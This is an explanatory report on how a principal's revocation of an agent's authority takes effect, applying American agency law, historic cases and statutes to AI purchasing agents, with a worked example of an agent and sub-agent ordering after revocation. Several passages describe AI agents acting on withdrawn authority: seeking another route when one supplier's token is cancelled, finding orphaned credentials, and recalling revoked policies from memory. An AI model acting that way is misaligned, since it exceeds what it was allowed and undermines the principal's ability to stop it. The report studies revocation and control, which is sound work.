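# Revoking an AI agent's authority: when it takes effect, and who bears the loss until the agent notices

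## What happens between revoking an agent's authority and the agent learning of it?

In the law of agency, a principal asks an agent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Shop assistants, estate agents and company buyers are all agents. Anyone the agent then deals with, such as a supplier or a customer, is a third party. The principal can later revoke, or withdraw, the agent's authority, but the agent may not hear of it at once, and third parties may hear later still. In the meantime, the agent may go on buying and signing in the principal's name. In this report, "the gap" means the time between the principal's revocation and the moment the agent can no longer act on the old authority.

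*Apparent Agency* (Open Textbooks, 2016) gives the example of Paul, who employs Arthur until the end of October. Since early spring, Arthur has bought materials at Lumber Yard and charged them to Paul's account, and he does so again on 1 November. Arthur knows his job has ended, but the yard hasn't heard, so it bills Paul. Suppose instead that Paul had dismissed Arthur by letter, and Arthur had not opened it before he bought the materials. Then neither Arthur nor the yard would know of the dismissal, and the yard would still bill Paul.

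Lawyers would ask whether Arthur had actual or apparent authority to make the purchase. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to him that the principal wants the act done. He has apparent authority if a third party, here the yard, reasonably believes that he has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Paying Arthur's bills for months without complaint could be enough, and so could giving him a job title. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives the example of a manufacturer that employs someone as its "purchasing agent" and so gives her apparent authority to make ordinary purchases.

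An agent's own assurances are usually not enough to establish its authority. In a Nebraska case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a son signed his mother's nursing home admission papers and an optional arbitration agreement. The court held that she had authorised him to sign only the required papers, and that she had done nothing from which the home could reasonably infer wider permission.

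The other term that matters is notice, which is broader than knowledge. A person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or have a duty to know it. Kleinberger illustrates "reason to know" with a buyer, Ahab, whose principal texts him to use a different ship. Ahab has let his phone battery run down and reads the text only after the cargo is aboard. He did not know of the change, but with a working phone he would have. A notification can also be effective without being read. Under Minnesota Statutes' *323A.0102 Knowledge and Notice*, a provision on partnerships, a person receives a notification when it comes to their attention or when someone duly delivers it to their place of business or to another place they hold out for receiving communications.

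### Instructions and credentials

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a language model, that can act as well as write. A language model alone turns text into more text, and as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*, somebody then has to carry out whatever it suggests. Developers change this by connecting the model to tools, which are functions that search a catalogue, send an email or submit an order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a host program shows the model a list of tools and the model produces a structured request to use one. The host then executes the request and returns the result, which may shape what the model does next.

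People already shop this way. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, mentions personal purchases on Amazon among the uses of AI agents, and Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 with taxes and fees. (Kleinberger's textbook holds that a computer program cannot be an agent in law, so "AI agent" describes what the software does and implies nothing about its legal standing.)

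An AI agent receives permission in two forms. One is an instruction, which is text the model reads, such as "keep the warehouse stocked" or "use our regular suppliers." Surapani and colleagues stress that other computers can check little of such an instruction. A request like "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, and the model works out a chain of operations from it. The text does not specify, in a form a machine could test, which operations, recipients or hours the user intended.

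The other form is a credential, or token, a piece of data that a computer system accepts as proof of permission, usually until a set expiry time. A supplier's ordering system typically has no access to the owner's conversation with the AI agent, so it checks the token instead. Many AI agents carry bearer tokens, which NIST warns will work for any person or program that presents them. A token that permits sending email usually does not specify which email, to whom, or for what task, and it does not expire just because the task is over. An AI agent may therefore hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

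Arthur also had both forms of permission, Paul's word and Paul's account at the yard. Telling Arthur to stop doesn't close the account. If Paul closes the account without telling Arthur, Arthur still thinks he is supposed to buy timber and may well drive to another yard.

Telling an AI agent to stop ordering from a supplier changes the text that the model will read next, but the supplier's system will still accept the agent's token. Cancelling the token closes one route to one supplier, but the instruction to keep the warehouse stocked remains in the model's input, and the agent may look for another way to carry it out. NIST's post raises the possibility that AI agents will find orphaned credentials, meaning ones left in place after their purpose has ended. Old instructions can persist too. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that AI agents still retrieved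 withdrawn policies from their stored memory.

Switching the program off is not enough either. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the end of a process shows only that this one process has ended. Before it stopped, it may have put a job in another company's queue or used its token to obtain a second token. This is presumably why *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal about software that operates people's online accounts for them, says revocation should both invalidate active credentials and stop pending automated work.

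### A distributor stops its purchasing

A distributor, for example, uses an AI purchasing agent to restock its warehouse from regular suppliers, and the AI agent places a $400 order every 12 seconds. The distributor is the principal and also the deployer, the party that puts the AI agent to work. A separate software company, the provider, built the AI agent and runs the service behind it. The AI agent has passed part of the task to a sub-agent, a second piece of software that has its own token and places one $400 order a minute.

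At 10:00:00 the owner sends the AI agent a message revoking its authority to buy. The message reaches the agent's queue five seconds later but goes unread until 10:02:00, because the agent is partway through a step (a batch of orders) and reads new messages only between steps. The agent's token remains valid until 10:15:00. Nobody sends anything to the sub-agent, whose token remains valid until 10:30:00. The owner does not tell the suppliers until 12:00:00.

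| Time | Event | AI agent's orders since 10:00:00 | Sub-agent's orders since 10:00:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Owner sends the revocation | 0 | 0 |
| 10:00:05 | Message reaches the queue | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 10:02:00 | AI agent reads the message | about 10 ($4,000) | about 2 ($800) |
| 10:15:00 | AI agent's token expires | about 75 ($30,000), if it has not stopped | about 15 ($6,000) |
| 10:30:00 | Sub-agent's token expires | no more | about 30 ($12,000) |
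| 12:00:00 | Owner tells the suppliers | no more | no more |

Real products do make messages wait in a queue. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, the documentation for a toolkit that developers use to build on its Copilot agent, describes two ways to deliver a message to an AI agent that is already working. By default, the message waits until the agent finishes its current turn, which is all of its work on one request. A developer can instead choose immediate delivery, which inserts the message before the next call to the model. Even then, any tool call the agent has already committed to finishes first, and GitHub describes the delivery as best-effort. In OpenClaw, another agent program, ordinary messages go into the active run by default, though they do not interrupt a tool call that is already running, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*.

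The sums are simple. The exposure is the value of one order multiplied by the number of orders that fit into the gap:

exposure = order value × (length of the gap ÷ time between orders)

If the AI agent stops as soon as it reads the message, its gap lasts 120 seconds, during which it places 10 orders worth $4,000. If it never reads the message and only expiry stops it, the gap lasts 900 seconds and it places 75 orders worth $30,000. The sub-agent places another 30 orders, worth $12,000, in its 30 minutes. So if both agents keep ordering until expiry, the distributor faces 105 orders worth $42,000.

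The middle case is the one I'd expect an owner to overlook.

The AI agent reads the message at 10:02:00 and obeys, and the owner sees it stop. The sub-agent received no message, so it continues until its token expires. The agent accounts for $4,000 of the $16,000 total, and the sub-agent, the slower of the two programs, accounts for $12,000.

The agent spent almost all of the first $4,000 during the 115 seconds the message sat in the queue. The message took five seconds to travel, less than the interval between two orders, so a faster network would save the distributor next to nothing. An AI agent that took in messages after every order might have placed one order too many instead of ten. The rate of work matters just as much, because this agent was spending $2,000 a minute, while a human buyer who placed one $400 order an hour would most likely have placed none in those two minutes. A principal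 would have little reason to worry about the same delay with the human buyer.

These amounts are the face value of orders that the owner no longer wanted. The actual loss may be smaller, because the distributor may be able to sell the stock, and a supplier may agree to cancel an order it has not yet shipped. The amounts are also based on the assumptions that the AI agent stops once it has read the message and that every supplier's system accepts a token until the exact moment it expires.

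### Authority, obligation and loss

The example raises three legal questions that are easy to run together.

*Was the AI agent still authorised?* This question concerns only the distributor and its AI agent, not the suppliers, and it has to be answered separately for each order. Kleinberger explains that courts test an agent's power to bind as of the moment of the particular transaction, except where the principal approves the act afterwards. The answer might therefore be different for an order placed at 10:00:04 than for one placed at 10:01:50.

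The number of orders placed with authority depends on which moment ends it. Whether that moment is the sending of the message or its arrival in the queue affects one order at most, but whether it is the arrival or the AI agent's reading of the message affects nearly all of the first ten. The Restatement makes a revocation effective when the other party has notice of it. When the agent is software, "notice" could plausibly mean the message's arrival at 10:00:05 or the agent's reading of it at 10:02:00. The sub-agent was sent no message, so any effect on its authority has to follow from the message to the AI agent that appointed it.

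*Is the distributor bound to the supplier?* Deciding whether the AI agent had authority does not settle this question because, as Kleinberger puts it, an agent's right to bind the principal is different from its power to do so, and an agent can have the power without the right. The suppliers' position also matters. They had filled orders from this agent before, their systems accepted its token, and they heard of the revocation only at noon, an hour and a half after the last token had expired. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a technical and legal system for controlling AI agents, similarly distinguishes withdrawing an agent's authority from ending what third parties may rely on.

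If a supplier can hold the distributor to an order, the distributor may still try to pass the cost on to someone else. If the supplier cannot, it may be left with goods it has packed and shipped without a buyer. When a human agent wrongly binds a principal, the principal can seek the money from the agent. But software has no money, and Riedl and Desai observe that the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents do not apply to it. That leaves three parties who might bear the loss: the distributor, which sent its message to one program and forgot the other; the provider, whose design left the message in a queue for 115 seconds; and the suppliers, who shipped the goods ordered.

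## When does a revocation take effect between principal and agent?

Whether the distributor's agent still had authority for an order placed at 10:01:50 depends on rules that courts developed for human agents. These rules are easier to follow if we imagine a human buyer in place of the AI agent.

The fullest modern statement of the common-law rules of agency is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements, which are not legislation. It writes them from the standpoint of a common-law court, which respects precedent but will not follow one that clashes with the rest of the law. According to the Institute's *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025), each section opens with a rule in bold type, the "black letter", followed by comments and illustrations. The Institute's members and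 Council approve all of these. The Reporter, the scholar in charge of the drafting, adds notes on the cases behind the rule, which are the Reporter's own work.

Judges can decline to follow a Restatement, but agency law offers them few alternatives. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott, who was the Reporter for the third Restatement, dates the last comprehensive American treatise to 1914 and credits the three successive Restatements (1933, 1958 and 2006) with making the states' rules more uniform. Seven states, including California and Montana, have put much of agency law into statutes, though DeMott finds that cases there often come out as they would at common law.

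### What the agent reasonably believes

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent believes when she acts. If the distributor's owner decides over breakfast to stop buying but tells nobody, his buyer still has authority to place an order at nine, because nothing has changed her belief about what he wants. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, treats the principal's consent as something he expresses in advance. That consent then "lurks" in the background and can bind him to a transaction he would by then prefer to avoid.

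The agent's belief must be reasonable as well as honest. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, the agent must read the principal's words as a reasonable person in her position would, taking account of any circumstances she has notice of. If a buyer has just seen the owner publicly announce that the business is leaving the timber trade, she can't rely on last year's instruction to keep timber in stock.

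### Revocation and the four kinds of notice

Under section 3.10(1), the principal revokes the agent's authority by a "manifestation" to her, meaning words or conduct that convey his decision. The revocation takes effect when she has notice of it. A note in the principal's diary is not a manifestation to the agent. A letter lost in the post may be a manifestation, but it does not give her notice.

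The rule applies whatever the owner and the buyer have agreed. If the owner hired the buyer for a year and promised not to withdraw her authority during that year, he can still withdraw it in March. DeMott notes that a principal has this power even where using it breaches a contract, so the buyer may be able to sue for her lost pay, but she can't go on buying. Likewise, if the buyer gives up her authority, that takes effect when the owner has notice.

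Section 5.01(3) lists four ways of having notice. The simplest is knowledge, as when the buyer answers the owner's phone call and hears that she is to stop.

An agent has reason to know that her authority has been revoked if facts she knows would lead a reasonable person to infer it. For example, if she comes back from lunch to find that her pass no longer opens the door, and she can see through the glass that a stranger is at her desk placing her orders, she has notice even though nobody has told her.

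An effective notification counts even if the agent hasn't read it, but it has to arrive. The partnership provision in the Minnesota Statutes distinguishes giving a notification, which means taking the steps reasonably required to inform somebody, from receiving one, and only receipt amounts to notice. By that standard, a letter revoking a buyer's authority has no effect while it is in the owner's out-tray, but it can end her authority once it reaches her in-tray, even before she reads it.

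She also has notice of anything she should know to fulfil a duty to someone else. If her job requires her to check a list of suspended suppliers each morning and she skips it, she has notice of what was on the list. This rule probably covers Ahab, the buyer who let his phone battery run down and missed his principal's text, because his failing was not staying reachable. Kleinberger uses him to illustrate reason to know, but under the Minnesota definition a person has reason to know only what follows from facts he already knows, and Ahab knew of nothing that pointed to a change of ship.

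An agent can therefore lose her authority while honestly believing that she still has it, which is hard to reconcile with the belief test in section 2.01. Arthur had not opened his dismissal letter when he bought materials on Paul's account. He had no reason to doubt that Paul wanted them, so on the belief test alone he had authority. But if the postman had delivered the letter to the address where Arthur takes his business mail, Arthur also had notice, and the revocation had taken effect under section 3.10. A court would most likely apply section 3.10 because it is the more specific rule. Still, a judge would probably be less comfortable doing so if the letter had arrived five minutes before the purchase than if it had arrived a week before.

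### Authority that ends without a message

Revocation is one of several ways that actual authority can end under section 3.06 of the Restatement. The others are the death or incapacity of a party, an agreed end date, events that a statute specifies, and a change of circumstances. A change of circumstances matters a good deal for an agent whose messages arrive late, because under section 3.09(2) actual authority ends once circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent to her acting for him.

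Suppose the buyer has standing orders to keep the warehouse full of flour, and she sees on a security camera that the building is flooding. The owner is on a flight and hasn't messaged her. She should conclude that he doesn't want more flour today, so she no longer has authority to order it. This is true even if she doesn't draw that conclusion, because the test is what she *should* conclude.

Most changes are less dramatic than a flood. A supplier might raise its prices by a fifth, or a rival might launch a better product, and the owner might or might not want to carry on. An agent who stops at every such sign is of little use, but never stopping will mean spending money the owner would have kept. The black letter of section 3.09(2) sets a standard of reasonableness and nothing more specific. In practice, the agent's best course when in doubt is to ask, which is easy for a person with a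 phone and a few minutes.

This rule and the notice rule overlap. The locked door and the stranger at the desk gave the buyer reason to know of a revocation that had already happened. Even if the owner had not yet revoked her authority, the same facts might have ended it under section 3.09(2), because they suggested that he no longer wanted her to act. She doesn't need to know which has happened before she stops.

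### Obeying a revocation, and powers that survive it

Once the buyer has notice of the revocation, she wrongs the owner if she keeps buying. Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's text, an agent must act only within her actual authority and must comply with all lawful instructions from the principal or people the principal designates. A message from the warehouse manager is therefore enough to stop her buying if the owner has put the manager in charge of purchasing. An instruction can also narrow her authority without ending it. For example, if she is told "nothing more from the Leeds supplier", she can still buy from others.

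Some powers look like an agent's authority but survive a revocation. Under section 3.12, a "power given as security" is one that the holder has for his own benefit or a third person's, to protect a property right or secure the performance of a duty. The creator must grant it when the duty or right arises, or in return for something of value. The usual example is a lender's power to sell the borrower's goods if the loan goes unpaid. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the borrower can't revoke that power. Under section 3.13, it ends when he repays the debt, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it benefits gives it up. Similar rules cover a shareholder's irrevocable proxy, which lets somebody else cast the shareholder's votes.

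The exception applies only if the power secures a duty other than those a principal ordinarily owes an agent. The distributor's owner could therefore revoke his buyer's authority even though he owes her commission. But if a bank had lent the distributor money and taken a power to sell the warehouse stock on default, the bank would keep that power regardless of what the owner told his buyer at 10:00:00.

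### When the principal dies

Nineteenth-century courts broadly accepted that a living principal who revoked was still bound by the agent's dealings before word of the revocation arrived. The fiercest argument about notice was over whether the same was true when the principal had died.

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1823 decision in *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*. In January 1820, Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt and offered the brig *Nereus* as security. A lawyer advised them to use a power of attorney instead of a mortgage, partly to avoid changing the ship's papers. Rousmanier gave Hunt the power to sell three-quarters of the brig if Rousmanier failed to repay the loan. In March, he borrowed another $700 on similar terms, against a schooner. He died insolvent in May, having repaid $200. When the ships came home, Hunt took possession and tried to sell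 Rousmanier's share, but the administrators of the estate forbade the sale.

Chief Justice Marshall reasoned that one man's power to act for another depends on the other's will, and so ceases when that will is withdrawn. Rousmanier had bound himself by contract and could not have revoked the power during his life, but his death ended it. Hunt had to sell in Rousmanier's name, and Marshall thought a conveyance in the name of a dead man "a manifest absurdity". A power would survive the death of the person who gave it only if it was "coupled with an interest", which here meant an interest in the ship itself and not just in the money from its sale. A mortgage would have given Hunt that interest, but on the lawyer's advice he had not taken one. He could only ask for some other remedy, on the ground that both men had meant the security to be effective.

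Hunt might well win today, because under section 3.13(2) a power that secures a duty survives the death of the person who created it if the duty does too, as a debt ordinarily does.

Hunt knew that Rousmanier was dead, so Marshall did not need to say what would happen if an agent did not know. In *Galt v. Galloway* (1830), Justice McLean remarked that an agent's act after the principal's death was void even if the agent was unaware of the death, but the outcome of that case did not depend on the point. Chancellor Kent, the author of the leading American commentaries, took the same view of English law, though he acknowledged that continental legal systems upheld such acts and called their principle "equitable". Justice Story, another standard authority, doubted that the common law was so harsh.

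The Ohio Supreme Court split on this question in *Ish v. Crane* (1862), where Judge Gholson objected that his colleagues were sacrificing an old principle to rescue a hard case. In August 1844 Samuel Crane, sick and by his own account "poor and needy", wrote to his cousin James La Ferry asking him to sell 160 acres of wild land for $500. Crane died on 28 December. Early in 1845 La Ferry agreed to sell half the land to Jacob Ish for $250, and Ish paid $50 down. Neither man knew that Crane had died. The guardian of Crane's children later took the other $200 and gave Ish a defective deed. Ish spent ten years on the land and made improvements worth at least $700. The heirs then sued to recover the land, although their guardian had spent nearly all of Ish's money on their keep.

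Chief Justice Sutliff, writing for the majority, held that La Ferry's contract bound Crane's heirs. He reasoned that when a principal invites people to deal with an agent, those who do so in good faith, without notice that the agent's authority has ended, can hold the principal to the deal after a revocation, or his estate after his death. He made an exception for acts that an agent can perform only in the principal's name, such as executing a deed under seal. The exception did not cover La Ferry's contract, which was an ordinary one made on Crane's behalf.

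Much of the opinion reviews the cases that a commentary called *American Leading Cases* had cited for the view that such acts are void. Sutliff found that only one of them, from Tennessee, had raised the question, and he complained that the court there had simply recited the general rule. He thought Kent's English cases also concerned the general rule and did not exclude the exception. In 1746 Parliament had protected people who took payment from a trader without knowing that he was secretly bankrupt. Sutliff also reasoned that agents whose principals had died must have caused the same trouble far more often, yet Parliament had passed no law to deal with it, so the common law presumably had no such defect to cure. The inference is ingenious but weak, because legislatures often leave bad rules in place.

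Gholson replied mainly that the majority bore the burden of proof. Everyone accepted the general rule, so anyone who asserted an exception had to produce a precedent, and he thought the majority had none. He also rejected the distinction between acting in a dead man's name and acting on his behalf, because he thought Marshall's reasoning ruled out both. Gholson probably had the stronger argument on the precedents, but Sutliff's rule looks fairer to someone in Ish's position.

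Ohio did not settle the matter for other states. In *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), New York's highest court held that death ended an agent's authority whether or not anyone knew of it, and that people who deal with agents assume that risk. The court cited a Vermont case in which a savings bank innocently paid a dead customer's agent, and the customer's administrator then recovered the money from the bank. According to the article *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the second Restatement (1958) kept the rule, with some exceptions, that death ends an agent's authority without notice to the agent.

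The third Restatement reversed this for human principals. Under section 3.07(2), the death of an individual principal ends the agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of the death. Under section 3.08(1), an individual principal's loss of mental capacity ends that authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. The Institute can't overrule a state's courts, however, and LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship*, a college text, still gives the older rule that death ends an agency even if the other party is unaware of it, and that later transactions are void.

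The rule is different for principals that are not individuals, such as companies. Under section 3.07(4), the agent's authority ends when the organisation ceases to exist, begins a process that will lead to that, or has its powers suspended, "except as provided by law". The black letter does not require notice. DeMott sets the two provisions side by side in a footnote.

The result is odd if the distributor is a company. If it dismisses its buyer at 10:00:00, she keeps her authority until she has notice. If it instead begins to dissolve itself at 10:00:00, her authority ends at once on the wording of section 3.07(4), even though she has had no more warning. The business-organisation statutes of the company's home state may soften this, and apparent authority may protect a supplier, because it does not end automatically when actual authority does. Even so, the section gives less protection to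 a buyer who works for a failing company than to one who works for an ailing sole trader.

### Two statutes

Legislatures have also made the end of an agency depend on notice, in different ways. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), revocation, death or incapacity ends the agency "as to every person having notice of the termination". An agency in Montana can therefore end at different times for different people. If the distributor were in Montana, the agency would end as to the buyer when she had notice and as to the suppliers at noon, when the owner told them.

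The California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010) contains nearly the same phrase, but in a section on other events, among them the end of an agreed term, the agent's death and the agent's own renunciation. Revocation and the principal's death fall under the next section, 2356, where they end the agency without any mention of notice to the agent. The section then adds that a good-faith transaction binds the principal or his heirs if the person dealing with the agent had no actual knowledge of what had happened. (Montana's annotators trace their section to this one and to a nineteenth-century draft code, so the two presumably once matched.)

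Ish would have won easily under the California wording. That wording also protects outsiders more than a notice rule does, because a supplier with an unopened letter in its in-tray has notice in the Restatement's sense but no actual knowledge. It protects the buyer herself less, because section 2356, read literally, ends her authority as soon as the owner revokes. But DeMott found that outcomes in the code states tend to follow the common law, so a California court might well hold that her authority lasted until she had notice.

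### Why wait for notice?

One reason is fairness to the agent. A buyer who acts without authority breaches her duty under section 8.09, and she may also have to compensate the other side, as an English court ordered in *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910). If her authority could end without her knowledge, she could protect herself only by calling the owner before every order, which would make her of little use to him.

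Fairness to the agent can't justify the whole rule, though, because a court could excuse the agent and still treat her authority as ended. English judges once did this in *Smout v. Ilberry* (1842), which Sutliff discusses. A Mr Ilberry sailed for China and died on the voyage out in October 1839. The news took five months to reach England, and in the meantime his widow bought £19 9s. worth of meat from the family butcher. The court held that she was not liable because she had done nothing wrong. An earlier case had held that a dead man's executors were not liable either, so the butcher had nobody to sue. Sutliff could not believe that a commercial nation would tolerate such a result.

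The other reason is that the principal controls when and how notice is sent. If he alone bears the loss from delay, he has reason to telephone rather than send a letter by second-class post. The same reasoning explains why an unread letter can be enough to end the agent's authority, which fairness to the agent does not explain. Once the letter reaches her in-tray, only she can open it, so he bears the risk of delay in transit and she bears most of the risk of delay after delivery. The rules on reason to know and on duties to know serve a similar purpose, because without them an agent who suspected a revocation could keep her authority by not checking.

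Control is a poor explanation of the rule on death, however. Samuel Crane could not notify his cousin once he had died, and his children were in no position to do it for him. The case for requiring notice of death therefore has to rest on fairness to the agent and to people like Ish, who had no practical way of checking each day whether a man in another county was still alive. The New York court's answer, that anyone who deals with an agent assumes this risk, would be more persuasive if such people could guard against it. The strongest argument on the other side is that the heirs had done nothing to cause the loss either. In Ish's case they had at least received his money, but an estate bound to a bad bargain may have received nothing useful.

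### The distributor's buyer

A human buyer working at the same pace and with the same timings as the distributor's AI agent would receive the owner's message in her inbox at 10:00:05. She would finish a batch of orders before reading it and stop at 10:02:00, having placed about 10 orders in those two minutes. How many of those orders lacked actual authority would depend on when she first had notice, or on whether circumstances had already ended her authority.

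| What happened | Rule | Her authority ends | Orders without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing gives her notice until she reads the message | Knowledge | 10:02:00 | None |
| A colleague tells her at 10:01:00 that the owner is cancelling all purchasing | Reason to know | 10:01:00 | About 5 ($2,000) |
| Her job requires her to check for messages at 10:00:30, and she doesn't | Duty to know | 10:00:30 | 7 or 8 (about $3,000) |
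| Her inbox is the agreed place for instructions | Effective notification | 10:00:05 | 9 or 10 (up to $4,000) |
| She saw the warehouse flood at 9:50:00 | Changed circumstances | 9:50:00 | About 60 ($24,000) |

In the last row, her authority ended ten minutes before the owner sent anything, so most of the unauthorised orders came before the revocation. No row has her authority ending at 10:00:00 merely because he pressed "send".

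If the buyer had authority for an order, the distributor is bound and she has done nothing wrong. If she didn't, she has breached her duty to the owner, who may be able to recover his loss from her, and the supplier has to rely on apparent authority to hold the distributor to the order. If she read the message at 10:02:00 and kept buying out of spite until 10:15:00, she would place another 65 orders, worth $26,000 in total, all without authority.

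The owner could have kept the total down by phoning her. If she had answered at 10:00:20, she would have placed only one or two orders after his decision, leaving little to dispute.

The harder dispute is whether her authority continued during the 115 seconds the message sat unread in her inbox. If she was free to look and chose not to, the owner has a good case that her authority ended on delivery, subject to the separate rules on when an electronic message counts as received. But if he had told her to finish each batch before reading her messages, she had no duty to look sooner, and she could fairly argue that her inbox was not a place for receiving urgent instructions during that time.

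## When can an agent still bind the principal after revocation?

A supplier that filled an order placed at 10:01:50 can probably hold the distributor to it, whether or not the owner's unread message had already ended the agent's actual authority. Under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. So a principal who revokes privately can still be bound by what the agent does afterward.

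Long before the Restatement, judges distinguished between when a revocation affects the agent and when it affects third parties. In *Ulrich v. McCormick*, an 1879 Indiana case, the trial judge had treated payment to a former agent as void even if the payer had not heard of the revocation. The appeal court held that this was wrong, quoting a treatise by Wharton which said that a revocation affects the agent once he actually learns of it, but does not affect people dealing with him in good faith until someone notifies them.

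In *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, Higgins imagines a collector who asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a table at an auction, and writes to tell the auctioneers. The collector later withdraws the request in a letter to the friend, who reads it, bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The collector owes the £40 because nobody told the auctioneers about the withdrawal. Higgins would say that the friend had lost his authority but kept his "power", and thinks lawyers would be less confused if they stopped calling the power a kind of authority.

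### What a private revocation leaves in place

A supplier relying on apparent authority has to show that it believed the agent was authorized, that this belief came from a manifestation by the principal, and that the belief was reasonable when the agent acted.

Telling the agent to stop doesn't take back the principal's earlier manifestation to the supplier, which may have been conduct rather than a statement. Kleinberger describes a caretaker who several times calls in a firm to mend a leaking roof. The building's owner pays each invoice, then refuses the next one because the caretaker "has no authority to order repairs". The firm can still collect, because the earlier payments count against the owner just as Paul's did at Lumber Yard.

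An agent can also still bind the principal if she accurately described her authority to the other party before the principal revoked or reduced it. In another of Kleinberger's examples, a buyer for a rodeo company truthfully tells a rancher that she can pay up to $2,500 for a horse. The company later cuts her limit to $1,700 without telling him, and three days after that she agrees to pay him $2,200. Kleinberger thinks the rancher should be able to hold the company to the deal.

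Revocation doesn't affect traceability, since it can't change where the third party's belief in the agent's authority came from. Traceability is more likely to fail because the third party had never heard of the principal. *NJ Appellate Division Contrasts Apparent Versus Actual Authority* (O'Donnell and Florez, 2025) describes a Jersey City property dispute in which the buyer did not know the owner existed until after signing. The buyer's claim of apparent authority failed.

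Apparent authority lasts only as long as the third party can reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized. In Kleinberger's example, a landlord dismisses her resident manager and mails notice to every tenant. The next morning, before the letter arrives, a tenant hands the manager his rent. The manager still has apparent authority to take it, but would not if the tenant had read the letter. Even if no letter ever comes, the tenant's belief becomes less reasonable as time passes, and large transactions call for more care than small ones.

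A hint that an agent lacks authority may be enough to oblige the third party to ask about it. In a Minnesota case that Kleinberger summarises, the president of a building contractor wrote to a supplier denying that the contractor owed it money. The supplier then telephoned a vice-president, who acknowledged the debt and signed a guarantee. The court held that the president's letter should have made the supplier question whether any other employee could overrule him.

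### Whom the principal has to tell

Older American authorities gave principals more definite instructions. Williston, in *The Law of Contracts*, wrote that a principal must directly notify everyone who has dealt with the agent. The principal must also protect people who have never dealt with the agent but know of the agency and might be misled, though a published notice is enough because the principal can't write to all of them. A principal who authorised only a single act need not notify anyone, because doing the act ends the agent's power.

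Kixmiller and Spencer, in *Business Law*, give the example of Roy Harkins, a collector whom a grocery company dismissed in September 1914 without telling anyone. From January he collected money in the company's name and absconded with it. Mrs Brown, who had paid him regularly for a year, gave him $18. Mrs Jones also paid him; she had never done so before but knew he had worked for the company. Neither has to pay again. Under Williston's rule, Mrs Jones would have had to pay again if the company had put a notice in the local paper, but the company would have had to tell Mrs Brown directly.

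Courts have also applied the duty to past dealers in more recent cases. In *Sherman Taff and Bangert PC v. Clark Equipment Company*, a Missouri appeal court ruled against a company whose litigation manager had appointed a lawyer named Taff and worked with him on multiple cases before leaving. The court held that a principal who doesn't tell past dealers that an agent has left is responsible for what the former agent does if they keep dealing with him without knowing.

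The black letter of section 3.11 uses only the test of reasonable belief and does not divide people into such classes. A supplier that learned of the revocation from a competitor would lose its protection even if the distributor never wrote to it. Still, a principal who wants to be safe should follow Williston. The distributor's suppliers are all past dealers, so the owner should contact each one, and a statement on the company's website would not be enough.

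### A collector in South Chicago

In October 1889 Philip Mannia agreed to buy a building lot from Maria Meeker for $400. He paid $100 down and owed the rest in three yearly instalments at 6 per cent interest, and she could declare the contract forfeited if he missed one. Most people in the settlement spoke Polish, so Meeker's estate agents, Frey & Schlund, employed a Polish speaker, M. S. Liebner, to help sell lots and collect payments.

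According to one of the partners, Liebner stopped working for the firm in early September 1891. On 17 October he called at the Mannias' house while Philip was out and asked for the money due. Mrs Mannia gave him $218, which covered two instalments and a year's interest, and he kept it. The firm's newspaper notice that he no longer worked for it appeared on 26 October, nine days after she paid him.

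In *Maria L. Meeker v. Philip Mannia* (1896), the firm's way of doing business had led its customers to believe that Liebner, an employee it later dismissed, could collect payments. Justice Craig, writing for the Illinois court, held that customers could act on that belief until somebody told them otherwise. He rejected the arguments of Mrs Meeker's lawyer that Mannia should have found out whether Liebner still had his job, and that an employer who dismisses someone has no duty to notify the world. Mannia got his deed without having to prove that the firm had sent Liebner to his door.

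The case is good authority but not a perfectly clean one. Craig doubted that the dismissal had taken effect when the firm said it had, because Liebner had collected money for it on 23 September without anyone objecting. The ruling on notice was therefore partly a fallback. Craig also wrote as though Mannia had dealt with Liebner before, but the only earlier interest payment recorded on Mannia's contract was over the firm's own signature. If Mannia merely knew of Liebner's job, a newspaper notice might have been enough, had it appeared in time. (Craig did not mention which language it was in.)

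He also quoted a limit on the rule, that a former agent can bind the principal only within the scope of the old authority. If Liebner had taken the $218 as a deposit on a house unconnected with the firm, Mannia would have lost it.

### A principal who could not give notice

Frey & Schlund could have warned the Mannias in time, but the husband in *Drew v Nunn* (1879) had no chance to warn his supplier. While he was well, he had held his wife out to the supplier as entitled to order goods on his credit. He later became insane, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes without paying for them. The supplier sued him after he recovered.

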